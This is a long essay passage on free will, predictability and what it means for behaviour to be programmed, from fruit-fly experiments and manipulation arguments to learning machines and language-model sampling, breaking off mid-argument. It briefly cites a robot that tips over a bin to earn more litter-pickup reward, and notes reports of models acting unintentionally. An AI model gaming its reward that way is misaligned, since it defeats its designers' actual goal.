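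Unpredictability helps animals survive, since a fly that always dodged the same way would be easy to catch. Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007), in *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, investigated where a fly's variability comes from. They glued each fruit fly to a hook on a device that measured how hard the fly tried to turn left or right. Thirteen flies flew on the spot for half an hour inside a blank, evenly lit drum. Although nothing around them changed, they kept making sudden turns.

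The simplest explanation for the timing of the flies' turns is noise, in the brain or in the equipment. If a turn were equally likely at every moment, the gaps between turns would be distributed like the gaps between clicks of a Geiger counter, but the flies' records had too many long gaps for that. Noise whose average rate varies at random could also produce long gaps. To test for this, Maye and colleagues shuffled each fly's gaps into a random order. Shuffling changed the pattern in the flies' records but made no clear difference to simulated noise of this kind, so the timing of a turn depended partly on earlier turns. Nonlinear models, in which a small difference can have large effects, were also better than linear ones at forecasting part of each record from the rest.

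Maye and colleagues concluded that noise alone cannot explain the turns and that a process in the fly's brain generates them. That process could be fully deterministic and still be impossible in practice to predict exactly, because tiny initial differences grow. They inferred this from statistical patterns in tethered flies and had not located the brain circuit.

Brembs, who took part in that study, adds that flies can reduce their variability. If a beam of heat comes on whenever a tethered fly turns left, the fly learns to turn left less often. Flies also differ from one another in ways that a single trial doesn't reveal. *Collective action or individual choice* reports an experiment in which about 70% of flies in a T-shaped maze walked into the bright arm rather than the dark one. When the experimenters retested the flies that had chosen each arm, both groups split in the same proportions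 as before, as would happen if every fly had the same 70% chance of choosing the bright arm. But when flies made ten choices each, those that had strongly preferred one side in the first five tended to prefer it in the last five.

Brembs thinks all this supports a biological notion of free will that animals can have to different degrees. He favours the view that one process in the brain generates possible actions and a second selects among them according to the animal's desires and motives. He accepts that the first process is not enough on its own, since nobody blames a person for the random convulsions of a seizure.

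The flies in the blank drum are evidence for the first process only, because they had nothing to select for, or at least nothing that the experimenters could identify. The flies that avoided the heat come closer to showing selection, because their turning came to depend on its results. But a stored score for turning left, like the one that explains a rat's habit, would also explain this.

Brembs also claims that predictability can never be a stable strategy in evolution, but he seems to generalise too far from predators and prey. Being predictable often helps people who cooperate, as when a clerk gets the keys to the shop because everyone knows the clerk is honest.

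### Telling people what they will do

Some philosophers have tried to base freedom on a limit to prediction that does not depend on chance. In 1960 Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, imagined a scientist who forecasts someone's decision from a complete description of her brain. The forecast may be correct as long as she does not see it. If she reads and believes it, her brain changes, and the description is out of date. The scientist could allow for this change and write a forecast that would come true if she believed it. But she would not be wrong to disbelieve that forecast, because her disbelief could make it false. MacKay inferred that, until she decides, there is no forecast she would be wrong to reject.

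In 1965, the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that an agent who wants above all to prove a forecaster wrong can do so if she has the same information and powers of calculation. She works out the forecast for herself and does something else. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied that Scriven had assumed that both parties have time to finish their calculations. Each has to take the other's calculation into account, and giving one enough time may leave the other with too little.

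A simple device can defeat forecasts in the same way. A lamp with a card reader could be wired so that a card marked "on" switches it off and a card marked "off" switches it on. Any forecast fed to the lamp on a card would then be wrong. But the lamp makes no choice, and an engineer who knows which card is coming can write the correct forecast on a slip of paper and seal it in an envelope. Aaronson makes the same point about people. Alice cannot always tell Bob what he will do, but she can let him open her sealed prediction afterwards, and he would probably be just as shaken.

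Unlike the lamp, which defies announced forecasts, the honest clerk still gives the money back when told that she will. If defying forecasts were the mark of choice, the lamp would be choosing and the clerk would not. A man who orders soup purely to defy his wife's prediction does choose the soup, but he does so because he wants to prove her wrong.

### A proof about deciders

Lloyd has a mathematical argument that no decision-maker can always know its own decisions in advance. He adapts Alan Turing's proof that no computer program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Lloyd's "deciders" are anything that takes in a yes-or-no problem and works out an answer by rules that a computer could follow. He gives a version in which deciders have a time limit, which depends on the length of the problem, and in which silence counts as "no". It goes like this:

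1. Number all the deciders and all the problems. Make a table in which f(d, k) is the answer that decider d gives to problem k within the limit.
2. Suppose that some method could work out any entry in the table within the same limit.
3. Use that method to build a new decider, g. Given problem k, it finds what decider k answers to problem k and gives the opposite answer: g(k) = NOT f(k, k).
4. Reversing an answer takes almost no time, so g also meets the limit. It must therefore have a row and a number of its own in the table.
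5. Now set g the problem that has its own number. Because g is in the table, its answer is f(g, g). Because of how we built it, its answer is NOT f(g, g).

An answer cannot be both yes and no, so the method we supposed in step 2 does not exist. Any method that works for every decider must sometimes take longer than the decider itself. Lloyd concludes that when people don't know what they will decide until they have thought it through, their uncertainty is what logic requires.

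Lloyd says that anyone who wants to predict our decisions must *on average* put in at least as much effort as we do, but his proof supports a weaker claim. The contradiction in step 5 shows only that a fully general method must *sometimes* be slower. It does not rule out a quick forecast of a particular person, such as those his wife made at every lunch, or a forecast made with a better computer. Lloyd notes that g is computable in roughly the square of the time limit, and Aaronson observes that Alice needs only slightly more computing power than Bob to simulate him.

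The decider g works like our lamp. It finds out what it is supposed to answer and answers the opposite. So the argument cannot distinguish choosing from being wired to do the opposite, and Lloyd does not quite say that it can. He offers a test for whether something is likely to *believe* it has free will. To pass, it must make decisions by reasoning that a computer could simulate, be able to model itself, and be unable to predict its own decisions. A thermostat fails because it has only two internal states and cannot model anything. Lloyd thinks that a phone's operating system could pass, since it manages its own memory and has to run its calculations to learn their results. It could do all of that while following rules that it did not set and never revises.

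Aaronson wants a kind of unpredictability that outsiders cannot overcome with more computing power. He distinguishes uncertainty with known odds, such as when a nucleus will decay or how a coin will land, from uncertainty without agreed odds, such as whether we will meet aliens in the next 500 years. Economists call the second kind *Knightian* uncertainty, after Frank Knight. Aaronson suggests that human decisions might be subject to it because they amplify microscopic details that go back to the early universe. Nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state, so a forecaster might never get those details without disturbing the brain. He says it is an open question whether brains work this way. He calls such unpredictability "freedom" and regards it as necessary but not sufficient for free will.

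Aaronson also raises a serious objection to his own proposal. Suppose an intelligent computer program breaks ties by consulting the movements of a gerbil in a box, and nobody can assign reliable probabilities to those movements. The program is then unpredictable in the required sense, but becomes predictable again if we disconnect the gerbil. It would be absurd to say that the gerbil gives the program its freedom. Aaronson answers that we can remove the gerbil and leave the program as it was, whereas a brain's noise may be impossible to separate from its thinking.

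That may be so, but it does not explain how the noise would help anyone act for a reason. We could connect the gerbil to the lamp and solder the parts together so that nobody could separate them without destroying the device. Nobody could then predict when the lamp would shine, with or without an envelope, but the lamp still would not be choosing when to shine.

### How predictable people are

In 2008 Chun Siong Soon and his colleagues used brain scans to predict which of two buttons people would press. Aaronson reports that their predictions came at least four seconds ahead and were right about 60% of the time. If the errors were evenly spread between the buttons, the scan reduced the uncertainty about each press from 1 bit to 0.97. Aaronson wrote a simple program that asked people to type G or H in any order and predicted each letter using only patterns in what they had already typed. It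 was right about 70% of the time, which reduces the uncertainty to 0.88 bits. Soon's team took steps to rule out the influence of earlier presses on their result, but Aaronson would like to see scans and pattern-matching compared directly.

Soon's participants, like Libet's, were only picking among options with no reason to prefer one over another, so the result is little guide to how well a scanner could predict whether someone would accept a job offer. A friend might well predict that decision more accurately than the scanner.

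People's movements look far more predictable. In 2010 Chaoming Song and his colleagues used mobile phone records to study where people go. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes their analysis of 45,000 users. They estimated the entropy S of each person's sequence of places, taking the order of visits into account, and converted it into an upper limit Π on how often an ideal forecaster could name the next place correctly:

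S = H(Π) + (1 − Π) log<sub>2</sub>(N − 1)

Here N is the number of places the person visits and H(Π) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability Π. With two options, the last term is zero, and the formula gives 99% for the clerk and 50% for the assistant with the coin. Song's team found a limit of about 93% for most people. For someone who visits 50 places, that corresponds to an entropy of about 0.76 bits, compared with 5.64 bits if she visited them all equally often and in random order.

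The 93% is the most an ideal forecaster could achieve, and no actual program had reached it. The figure also depends on what counts as a prediction. *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility* (2016) argues that it is so high mostly because people stay where they are. Someone asleep at home at two o'clock will probably be there at three. For actual movement, the limit falls to about 71%. *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* (2016) cites work that put the limit at 81–85% by considering which places a person could reach next. *Contrasting social and non-social sources of predictability in human mobility* (2021) reports a typical limit of only about 40% on Gowalla, a service where people recorded the places they visited.

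We can't learn from these figures why people went where they did. An office worker is at her desk on Tuesday morning partly because she took the job and wants to keep it, and she would be elsewhere if her son were ill. *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* also mentions a study of Haiti after the 2010 earthquake, which found a limit as high as 85%. The earthquake must have changed many people's reasons for travelling, and presumably where they went, but their movements were still highly regular.

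The most ambitious attempt to predict people's decisions in general is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues presented as a model of human cognition in *Centaur* (2024). They built it by further training Llama 3.1 70B, a large language model, on Psych-101, a collection of data from psychology experiments. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Centaur predicts human behaviour remarkably well on a set of tests its makers devised, and they consider it a candidate for a unified theory of cognition.

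Critics accept Centaur's predictions but reject the theory. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur includes no account of the mechanisms of thought. Centaur could probably learn any statistically regular data, including data that no human produced and patterns that no human would show, so it models behaviour but not cognition. The objection seems right about explanation, since a model can predict something without explaining it, as a tide table predicts high water without mentioning the moon.

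For the same reason, Centaur's accuracy doesn't show whether the people in the experiments were choosing. If an experiment offers £5 or £10, a model can learn to forecast "£10" from past answers alone, although participants take it because they want more money. We could find out more by changing what participants want without adding the change to the model's input. Suppose we privately told half of them that the £10 would go to a cause they detest. If the model's forecasts for that half stayed correct, their answers would not depend on what they wanted. If the forecasts failed until we added this fact to the description of the experiment, the model's earlier accuracy would also have depended on people's reasons.

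## Whether behaviour installed by someone else can be one's own

A person's behaviour can depend on what they want and still be exactly what someone else planned, if the planner also arranged for them to want it. In this second sense of "programmed", another agent has installed the behaviour. B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two* describes a community that works this way. Its founder, Frazier, says that the members can do whatever they want, but he has conditioned them since childhood to want only what they can have. The philosopher Robert Kane calls this *covert non-constraining control*, because Frazier forces nobody and nobody feels controlled.

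The members of Walden Two make choices by the definition in the first section, since they take one thing over another in light of what they want. It is less clear that the choices are their own, in the sense that they, rather than Frazier, deserve the credit or blame. Philosophers have mostly treated this as a question about moral responsibility, and incompatibilists have used cases like this to argue that nobody is responsible for anything if determinism is true.

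### Professor Plum and Ernie

The best-known argument of this kind comes from the American philosopher Derk Pereboom, who tells four stories in which Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. McKenna, in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, summarises them roughly as follows:

- **Case 1.** Neuroscientists created Plum and control him by a kind of radio. They produce his every state from moment to moment, including the reasoning that ends in the killing.
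- **Case 2.** Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to weigh reasons in an often selfish way. They cannot control him afterwards, but in his circumstances the program leads inevitably to the killing.
- **Case 3.** Plum is an ordinary human being whose home and community trained him to be just as selfish, when he was too young to resist.
- **Case 4.** Plum had a normal upbringing in a world where determinism is true, and he is just as selfish.

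Pereboom stipulates that Plum meets the main conditions that compatibilists have proposed for acting freely. No irresistible desire drives him, he acts in character and approves of the desire he acts on, and he can adjust his behaviour to reasons, including moral ones. The argument then runs:

1. Plum is not responsible for the killing in Case 1.
2. No difference between Cases 1 and 2 affects his responsibility, and the same goes for Cases 2 and 3, and for Cases 3 and 4.
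3. So Plum is not responsible in Case 4.
4. The best explanation of all this is that causes beyond Plum's control determined what he did.
5. So nobody is responsible for an act that such causes determine.

Case 1 is meant to persuade the reader that Plum is not responsible. Case 2 is meant to show that a delay between the programming and the act doesn't make him responsible, and Case 3 that familiar methods of programming leave him no more responsible than exotic ones. In Case 4, nobody has designed Plum's character.

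In Alfred Mele's *zygote argument*, Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She creates a zygote in a woman called Mary and never interferes again, having worked out that the zygote will grow into a man, Ernie, whose action will bring the event about.

1. Ernie is not responsible for what he does.
2. Nothing that affects responsibility distinguishes the way Ernie's zygote came to exist from the way any human zygote does in a deterministic universe.
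3. So no human being in a deterministic universe is responsible for anything.

Diana finishes her work before Ernie has a mind, so nobody can reply that she damaged or bypassed it. Mele is undecided about compatibilism and does not claim that the argument succeeds.

### Holding Plum responsible

McKenna takes what he calls the hard line against Pereboom's argument by rejecting its first premise. Those who take the soft line instead look for a difference between the manipulated person and an ordinary determined one. McKenna thinks this usually only postpones the problem, because an incompatibilist can rewrite the story to remove the difference.

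His own reply takes the cases in reverse order, starting with Case 4, in which Plum grew up like anyone else and can feel remorse, resentment and gratitude. Someone who has not made up her mind about determinism should regard Plum's responsibility in this case as unsettled. If no difference between neighbouring cases matters, his responsibility is also unsettled in Case 1.

Pereboom answers that an undecided person should be willing to learn from a clearer case, and that Case 1 is clearer. McKenna accepts that Case 1 counts in favour of incompatibilism but denies that it settles the matter. Suppose someone is 90% sure that Plum is not responsible in Case 1 and 50% sure in Case 4. If she accepts the second premise, she can't keep both figures, but the premise doesn't determine which she should change.

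McKenna describes a case that supports the opposite conclusion. When Ann was a child, one of her parents died slowly while undergoing an early, brutal form of chemotherapy. She came to believe that life should be lived to the full because there may not be much of it. She did not choose the experience that gave her this value, yet she regards it as a source of her freedom, and most people would hold her responsible for living by it. Pereboom concedes that such cases count against his view.

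Ann's history resembles Case 3 much more than Case 1, and Case 1 may not belong in the series. Buckareff (2025) argues in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* that a person under such direct control does not act intentionally at all. If the scientists produce each of Plum's thoughts separately, sudden pity would have stopped him only if they had let it. His reasons would then make no difference to what he does, and he would not be choosing. McKenna prefers a reading in which the scientists' signals make up Plum's reasoning instead of replacing it, but on that reading Plum is much less obviously a puppet.

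### Sally's new values

A soft-line reply may appeal to how a person came by her values. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) describes two killers Mele uses to support this appeal. Chuck enjoyed torturing animals when he was young but had qualms about it, so he set out to rid himself of those qualms and succeeded. He now kills people. Sally was one of the kindest people on Earth until last night, when psychologists erased her values while she slept and gave her Chuck's. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George. The desire surprises her, but it fits all her other values and she sees no good reason against it, so she kills him.

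Many people would blame Chuck but not Sally, although the two have much the same values and abilities when they kill. Harry Frankfurt would have to hold both responsible, because he thought how freely a person acts does not depend on where her motives came from.

Mele's explanation is that the psychologists bypassed Sally's capacity to control her own mental life. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* describes such views as concerned with capacities like critically assessing and maintaining one's values. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set a more positive condition, that people must make the mechanism behind their actions their own. People normally do this while growing up, by coming to see themselves as agents whose choices affect the world and as fair targets of praise and blame. Pereboom explains in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* that Fischer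 uses this condition to excuse Plum in Case 1 but not in Case 2, where the interference came before Plum's life began.

Views on which responsibility depends on an agent's history have more trouble explaining why Ernie would not be responsible, because he had no capacities for Diana to bypass when she created him. Fischer accepts that her plan doesn't rule out his responsibility. In *Zygote Argument Remixed* he argues that even if a couple conceive a child so that he will do a specific thing thirty years later, their plan is irrelevant to whether he is responsible for doing it.

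Nomy Arpaly points out that a religious conversion or the birth of a child can also suddenly transform people's values without their control, and that we still hold them responsible afterwards. Mele replies that people in these cases can usually accept or reject what has happened to them, whereas Sally could not. De Marco and Cyr also discuss Natalie, who changes as Sally did, but because of a freak electromagnetic storm. If Natalie is not responsible either, then Sally is excused because of how she acquired her values, and it hardly matters that another person caused the change.

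McKenna suggests a compromise: Sally is as responsible as Chuck for the killing, but Chuck is also responsible for having become a killer. This explains some of the difference in our reactions, though probably not all of it. In another of Mele's stories, the psychologists make Chuck as sweet as Sally was, and he does good deeds. Many people would give him no credit for them, so our reaction to Sally can't be due only to pity for her.

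### Diana as the better explanation

Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias compare a manipulated agent with the manipulator as explanations of the agent's act. Tierney and Glick describe Deery and Nahmias's example in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*. Danny, conceived in the usual way in a deterministic universe, finds a wallet containing $500, thinks about returning it, but keeps the money. Manny lives exactly the same life, but Diana assembled his zygote so that he would keep the money.

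Both men's decisions cause the theft, since either man would have left the money alone if he had decided to. Deery and Nahmias say that a person is responsible only if his decision is also the *causal source* of the act, meaning that no other cause has a stronger connection with it. They judge the strength of a connection in two ways:

1. *Reliability*: with the circumstances held fixed, over how wide a range of changes to the cause can we predict the effect?
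2. *Stability*: over how wide a range of circumstances does the connection hold?

Suppose there are twenty variations on the evening, with changes such as rain, a different wallet or a police officer round the corner. Danny's decision to steal might lead to a theft in eighteen of them. No event in his distant past leads to a theft in as many, because a small change in the circumstances would have made those earlier events lead to something else. Danny is therefore the source of his theft. Manny's decision also leads to a theft in eighteen. But Diana wants this theft and would have planned differently to allow for the rain or the officer, so her decision leads to it in all twenty, which makes her the source of Manny's theft.

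Tierney and Glick object that the two measures, reliability and stability, can give different results. A mafia boss hires an assassin, who decides to poison the victim's dinner on a Thursday. The assassin's decision is the more reliable cause, because he could have chosen another day or method, and each choice would have led to a different murder. The boss's decision is the more stable cause, because his money gives the assassin a reason to get round obstacles. If stability matters more, the assassin is not the source of a murder that he planned and carried out. If reliability matters more, Manny may be the source of his theft after all, in which case the reply to the manipulation argument fails. Deery and Nahmias allow two people to share responsibility when their decisions are equally strong causes, but that requires a way of combining the two measures.

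An incompatibilist can also replace Diana with a machine that formed by accident and intends nothing. In cases where nobody ensures the outcome, Deery and Nahmias take the hard line and say that Manny can be responsible. Their more recent *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails* argues that determinism does not make perfect prediction possible in a world with laws like ours, so Diana could not do what the story requires. This objection may not help much, since manipulation seems to excuse people even when it is imperfect. De Marco and Cyr mention versions in which the victim has a small chance of passing out just before the decision, and she still seems not to be responsible if she goes through with the act.

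Still, the idea of stability captures something about ordinary upbringing. Parents who want an honest daughter may try one school and then another, but they can't ensure that she will return a particular wallet on a particular evening in thirty years. Frazier has more control than they do, and Diana has more than Frazier. Being the source of what another person does would then be a matter of degree.

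### Asking people who are not philosophers

Pereboom and Mele rely on readers' reactions to their stories, so it matters how widely people share those reactions. In 2005 Nahmias and three colleagues told students about a supercomputer that works out from the laws of nature, before a man called Jeremy is born, that he will rob a bank on a certain day. The computer is always right, and Jeremy robs the bank. Of the students, 76% said that he did so of his own free will, and 83% said that he was to blame.

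Two years later, Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe got both answers by varying the question. They described a universe in which earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including people's decisions. When asked whether anyone in that universe could be fully morally responsible, 86% of participants said no. Other participants read that a man in the same universe had killed his wife and children by burning down his house so that he could be with his secretary, and 72% held him fully responsible. Anger may have distorted their judgement, or the details may have reminded them that he was a person. When McKenna advises filling in Plum's emotional life, he assumes that such details improve people's judgement.

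Neither study involved a manipulator. Murray and Lombrozo (2017) found in a series of experiments that people hold a manipulated agent less responsible, and that the effect is greatest when the manipulation bypasses the agent's own mental states. This fits the complaint about what the psychologists did to Sally. It gives less support to the inference from Plum in Case 1 to Plum in Case 4, whose mental states nobody bypassed.

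Psychologists have also studied how people judge robots, which are clearly programmed. In 2014 Andrew Monroe, Kyle Dillon and Bertram Malle compared people's judgements of humans and artificial agents. People granted free will mainly to agents they thought could choose and act intentionally, and whether the agent had a soul made little further difference. In a later study of humanoid robots, Nahmias, Corey Allen and Bradley Loveall found that people who thought a robot could feel emotions were more willing to attribute free will to it. This correlation doesn't show which judgement comes first. But if people thought that being built by someone was enough to rule out free will, their answers should not have depended on what else the robot could do.

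### Learning and wiring

The American philosopher Fred Dretske proposed a different test in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). A thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as the room cools and switches on the heating. The bend controls the heating because an engineer connected the two, and he did so because *he* knew that the bend indicated the temperature. If he had connected the strip to the garage door, the same bend would have opened the door.

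By contrast, a bird can learn to avoid Monarch butterflies, which taste foul, by eating one and getting sick. Seeing the butterfly put the bird's brain into a state that indicated a Monarch, and because sickness followed, that state now makes the bird turn away. Nobody else set up this connection. Dretske concluded that the bird has its own reason for turning away, because the state controls its movements as a result of what it indicated in the bird's own experience.

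Most behaviour that depends only on genes fails this test. A digger wasp goes back into her burrow every time someone moves her cricket because her ancestors left more young that way, whatever she has learned from her own visits. But the *Ammophila* wasp finds each of her nine nests using a memory she formed when she dug it. The same animal can therefore have both kinds of behaviour.

The test also gives plausible answers about Sally and Ernie. On her first morning, Sally's new values control her because psychologists implanted them, and nothing in her own life gave them that role. Ernie learned everything he knows in the usual way, so on Dretske's account his reasons are his own, whatever Diana intended.

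Upbringing is harder to classify. A girl may learn to be honest because she notices that her lies hurt her friends. In a sect, she may learn to report her brother's doubts because she is praised for it. Dretske's test counts both behaviours as her own because she learned them from experience, even though the sect's leaders arranged the praise to make her an informer. A habit also passes the test, even after the person no longer wants its result. So learning can make behaviour a creature's own even if the creature didn't choose it or someone else designed it.

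Training a language model raises a similar difficulty. Engineers repeatedly adjust the model's internal connections according to how well its outputs score, rather than writing its replies themselves. A state inside the model may therefore come to control what it produces because of what that state indicated during training, which makes the model's case closer to the bird's than to the thermostat's. But sickness was bad for the bird, and it is unclear whether a low score is bad for the model. The engineers also chose what to score, much as the sect chose what to praise.

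The philosopher Margaret Boden's *Autonomy and Artificiality* (1993) suggests that behaviour installed by someone else can be one's own to a greater or lesser degree. It describes simulated insect-like robots whose controlling networks evolved over many generations. If a task needed only one eye, the other sometimes lost its connection to the network. The researchers had set the task, but nobody had designed a one-eyed robot. Boden's dimensions of autonomy include how far a system generated its own controlling mechanisms, how far its past experience shapes its responses, and how far it can reflect on its mechanisms and modify them.

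### When the approval came from outside too

If the girl from the sect grows up, reflects on what the leaders taught her and still approves of it, perhaps it has become hers. Frankfurt held that people act freely when they act on desires that they want to act on. But Frazier could install that approval in the members of Walden Two along with the desires. Kane uses the members as an objection to Frankfurt because they are wholeheartedly content with their desires.

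The objection becomes general if we put it this way:

1. A disposition is a person's own only if she endorses it from an attitude that is her own.
2. That attitude is her own only if she endorses it from a further attitude that is also her own.
3. She has not endorsed an endless series of attitudes, so the series ends in one that she simply found in herself.
4. So none of her dispositions are her own.

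Daniel Dennett answers a related argument about free will by comparing it to a proof that mammals don't exist. Every mammal has a mammal for a mother, and there cannot have been infinitely many mammals, so there have never been any. The proof fails because mammals evolved gradually from animals that were not mammals. Dennett thinks that acts that are up to us likewise developed gradually from events that were not. Vallicella, in *Dennett on the Consequence Argument Against Compatibilism*, objects that Dennett has not said which premise about freedom is false, although we can say which premise about mammals is.

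The second premise of the argument about endorsement is false. A person can use one attitude to examine another before the first is fully her own. Suppose a woman's parents taught her to be truthful and to obey her father, and she discovers that he is cheating his workers. She tells the workers, and stops believing that she owes him obedience. Later, a friend hiding from a violent husband teaches her that truthfulness has limits. Her parents gave her both of the values she started with, but they did not install the values she has now, and they might well dislike them. The values she has kept are more her own than they were, because they have survived comparison with her other values and her experience.

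Her temperament and circumstances may have determined each revision, as an incompatibilist will say, but then the same sort of causes determined her parents' wish for an obedient daughter. If an attitude is never a person's own when earlier causes determined it, the parents' wish was not their own either, and we can no longer say that the behaviour is theirs and not hers. The regress may support the view that nobody chooses freely, but it does not help to show that one person programmed another.

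Endorsement counts for more when something in the person could have opposed it. When Sally reflects on her wish to kill George, the only values she can consult are Chuck's, so her approval counts for very little. If the psychologists had overlooked her pity, she might have looked at George and been horrified at herself. Frazier's people are harder to judge, since they may have kept the ability to object and never found a reason to use it. Frazier could find out by showing them exactly how he conditioned them and how people outside live, then seeing whether they still wanted to stay.

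## How machines produce their responses

Unlike the children Frazier worked with, a machine has no wants of its own when an engineer starts building it, so it can seem that a machine only does what it was programmed to do. Ada Lovelace made a similar remark in the 1840s about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) quotes her as saying that the Engine had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

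Turing answered that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had been too hurried to work out what they would do. He thought that people who deny machines can surprise us assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. He had also put a small program on the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another, and he defied anyone to predict from its outputs what it would return for a new number.

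The Manchester program does little to weaken Lovelace's argument that machines do not originate anything. It carried out its orders exactly, and it baffled people only because they could not see those orders. Whether a machine originates anything depends on how much its makers decided in advance, which varies a great deal between machines.

### A thermostat and a table of conversations

The room's temperature determines a thermostat's output. The engineer decided what the device would do and when, so "it only does what it was programmed to do" is fully true of it.

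In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could converse sensibly even though all its replies were programmed in advance. Its makers write down every sensible conversation lasting, say, an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After each later remark, it finds one that matches the whole exchange so far. Nobody could build this machine because it would have to store too many conversations. If a person could make only a thousand different remarks at each turn, a table covering thirty turns would need about 10<sup>90</sup> entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms.

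Suppose the woman with the two job offers consulted this machine. If she said her father was ill, it would advise her to stay, and if she said he had recovered, it might advise her to go. The automatic till could fail when a customer did something its designers had not thought of, but the makers of Block's machine have provided for everything. They did all the weighing when they wrote the entries. Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence of its own and displays only theirs. If he is right, no test of what a machine says can show that it chooses, and we also have to know how it arrives at its answers.

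### Written rules and search

Most programmers write general rules instead of individual answers. For example, the engineers of an automatic braking system wrote a rule that covers a particular child on a particular road, even though they never considered her case.

Rules can produce behaviour that their author never described. Boden describes Boids, simulated birds that Craig Reynolds created in 1987. Each Boid keeps a minimum distance from other objects, matches the average velocity of its neighbours and moves towards the centre of the group around it. When the flock meets an obstacle, it divides, flows round both sides and joins up again, although none of the three rules refers to a flock. Here "programmed" means that the behaviour follows from rules somebody wrote, whether or not anybody had it in mind.

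Written rules can also fail badly in situations their author did not foresee. Boden recalls early robots that planned their movements in detail but could get stuck in pointless repetition, rather like Fabre's wasps, when they met some unexpected feature of the room.

A traditional chess program follows written rules too, but it uses them to compare alternatives. It lists its possible moves, works out the opponent's replies to each, and scores the resulting positions. If it looks one reply ahead, it uses this rule:

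value of a move = the lowest score that any of the opponent's replies can produce

If one move leads to a score of +3 or −5, depending on the opponent's reply, and another leads to +1 or 0, a chess program plays the second because its worst outcome is 0 rather than −5. Real programs look many moves ahead, and their programmers usually don't know which move the program will play. The team that built Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not have beaten him themselves.

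The chess program would also pass a version of the devaluation test. If we changed its scoring so that losing counted as the best result, it would select moves that led towards losing from its next turn, without any retraining. A program that played from a table of stored moves would keep making the old winning moves until somebody rewrote the table entry by entry. The chess program therefore selects moves in light of a result, though most people would say it has no stake in that result. The programmer supplied the scoring, and the program does not evaluate whether winning is worthwhile.

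### Rules that nobody wrote

Turing's proposal for a machine that learns was a better reply to Lovelace than his point that machines often surprised him. He suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, instead of writing one that simulates an adult's. A reward would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and a punishment less likely. He said that these definitions do not assume the machine has feelings. Rewards and punishments convey little information. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing, and was hit for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Turing therefore also wanted the machine to learn to obey orders given in a language.

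Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant" of what is going on inside it. He thought this made Lovelace's view, that a machine can do only what we *know how* to order it to do, look strange. He seems to be right about this, because a teacher can get a pupil to do something without knowing how the pupil does it.

Turing explained that a program can change its lesser rules while the rules governing those changes stay fixed, and he compared the fixed rules to the Constitution of the United States. In the model of the rat and the lever, for example, an engineer would write the rule for updating Q, but the value of Q would come from the rewards. Such a machine is "programmed" only in the sense that somebody wrote the procedure by which it acquires its responses and decided what to reward. Even the reward may lead to behaviour its designer didn't intend,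 as when a robot that earns a point for each piece of litter it picks up learns to tip over the bin so that it has more to pick up.

A system that has learned only stored scores is in one way further from choosing than the chess program, even though people wrote the chess program's rules. If the reward becomes worthless, the system will keep acting as before, like the heavily trained rats, whereas the chess program adjusts immediately. So machines do not necessarily get closer to choice as their makers specify less. Some later chess programs, such as AlphaZero, both learn to judge positions by playing against themselves and search ahead.

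People can also read a rule without understanding its effects. Boden describes a program by the computer artist Karl Sims that makes random changes to a formula for drawing pictures. Sims picks the pictures he likes, and the program changes their formulas again. He can look up the formula behind any picture, but often can't say why it produced that picture.

### One word from a language model

A language model is a large network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers can read all of these numbers, but nobody wrote them. In the first stage of training, an automatic procedure alters them to make the model better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text that people have written. Developers then usually train the model further by rewarding good replies.

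To produce a reply, the model computes a score for each word that could come next. A formula called the *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities:

P(word) = e<sup>score/T</sup> ÷ (the sum of e<sup>score/T</sup> over all the words)

T is the *temperature*, which the user or developer sets. The program then draws a word at random according to these probabilities (*sampling*), adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next word.

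Suppose that an official asks a model whether to keep an envelope that a builder has pushed across the desk, and that the reply can begin only with "No", which scores 2, or "Yes", which scores 1. At a temperature of 1, e<sup>2</sup> is about 7.39 and e<sup>1</sup> about 2.72, so the probability of "No" is 7.39 ÷ 10.11, or 73%. Other temperatures give other probabilities:

| Temperature | "No" | "Yes" |
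|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 38% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% |
| Approaching 0 | Approaching 100% | Approaching 0% |

At a temperature of exactly 0 the formula would divide by zero, so programs simply take the word with the highest score.

The random draw determines which word appears, but the temperature never changes which word scores higher. If the official added that the envelope held only a thank-you card, "Yes" might well score higher. Any sensitivity to reasons must therefore lie in whatever produces the scores, just as we had to look at what produces the drift in a person's decision.

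The draw can still have lasting effects. If it produces "Yes", every later score depends on a text that begins with "Yes", and the model may then explain why keeping the envelope is fine. That explanation played no part in producing the answer, just as the applicant's experience didn't explain the choice made by the manager who was swayed by an accent. But the model may also correct itself, so one unlucky word doesn't always decide the advice.

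In 2026 several developers reported that their models had acted in ways nobody intended. This does not by itself show that the models chose their actions, since a bridge can also collapse without its engineers intending it.

### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models are not morally responsible for what they produce. The argument, which appeared at a leading machine-learning conference, has three premises about responsibility and one about the models:

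1. Moral responsibility requires *commitment-bearing agency*, which means being able to answer for an action, justify it or disown it.
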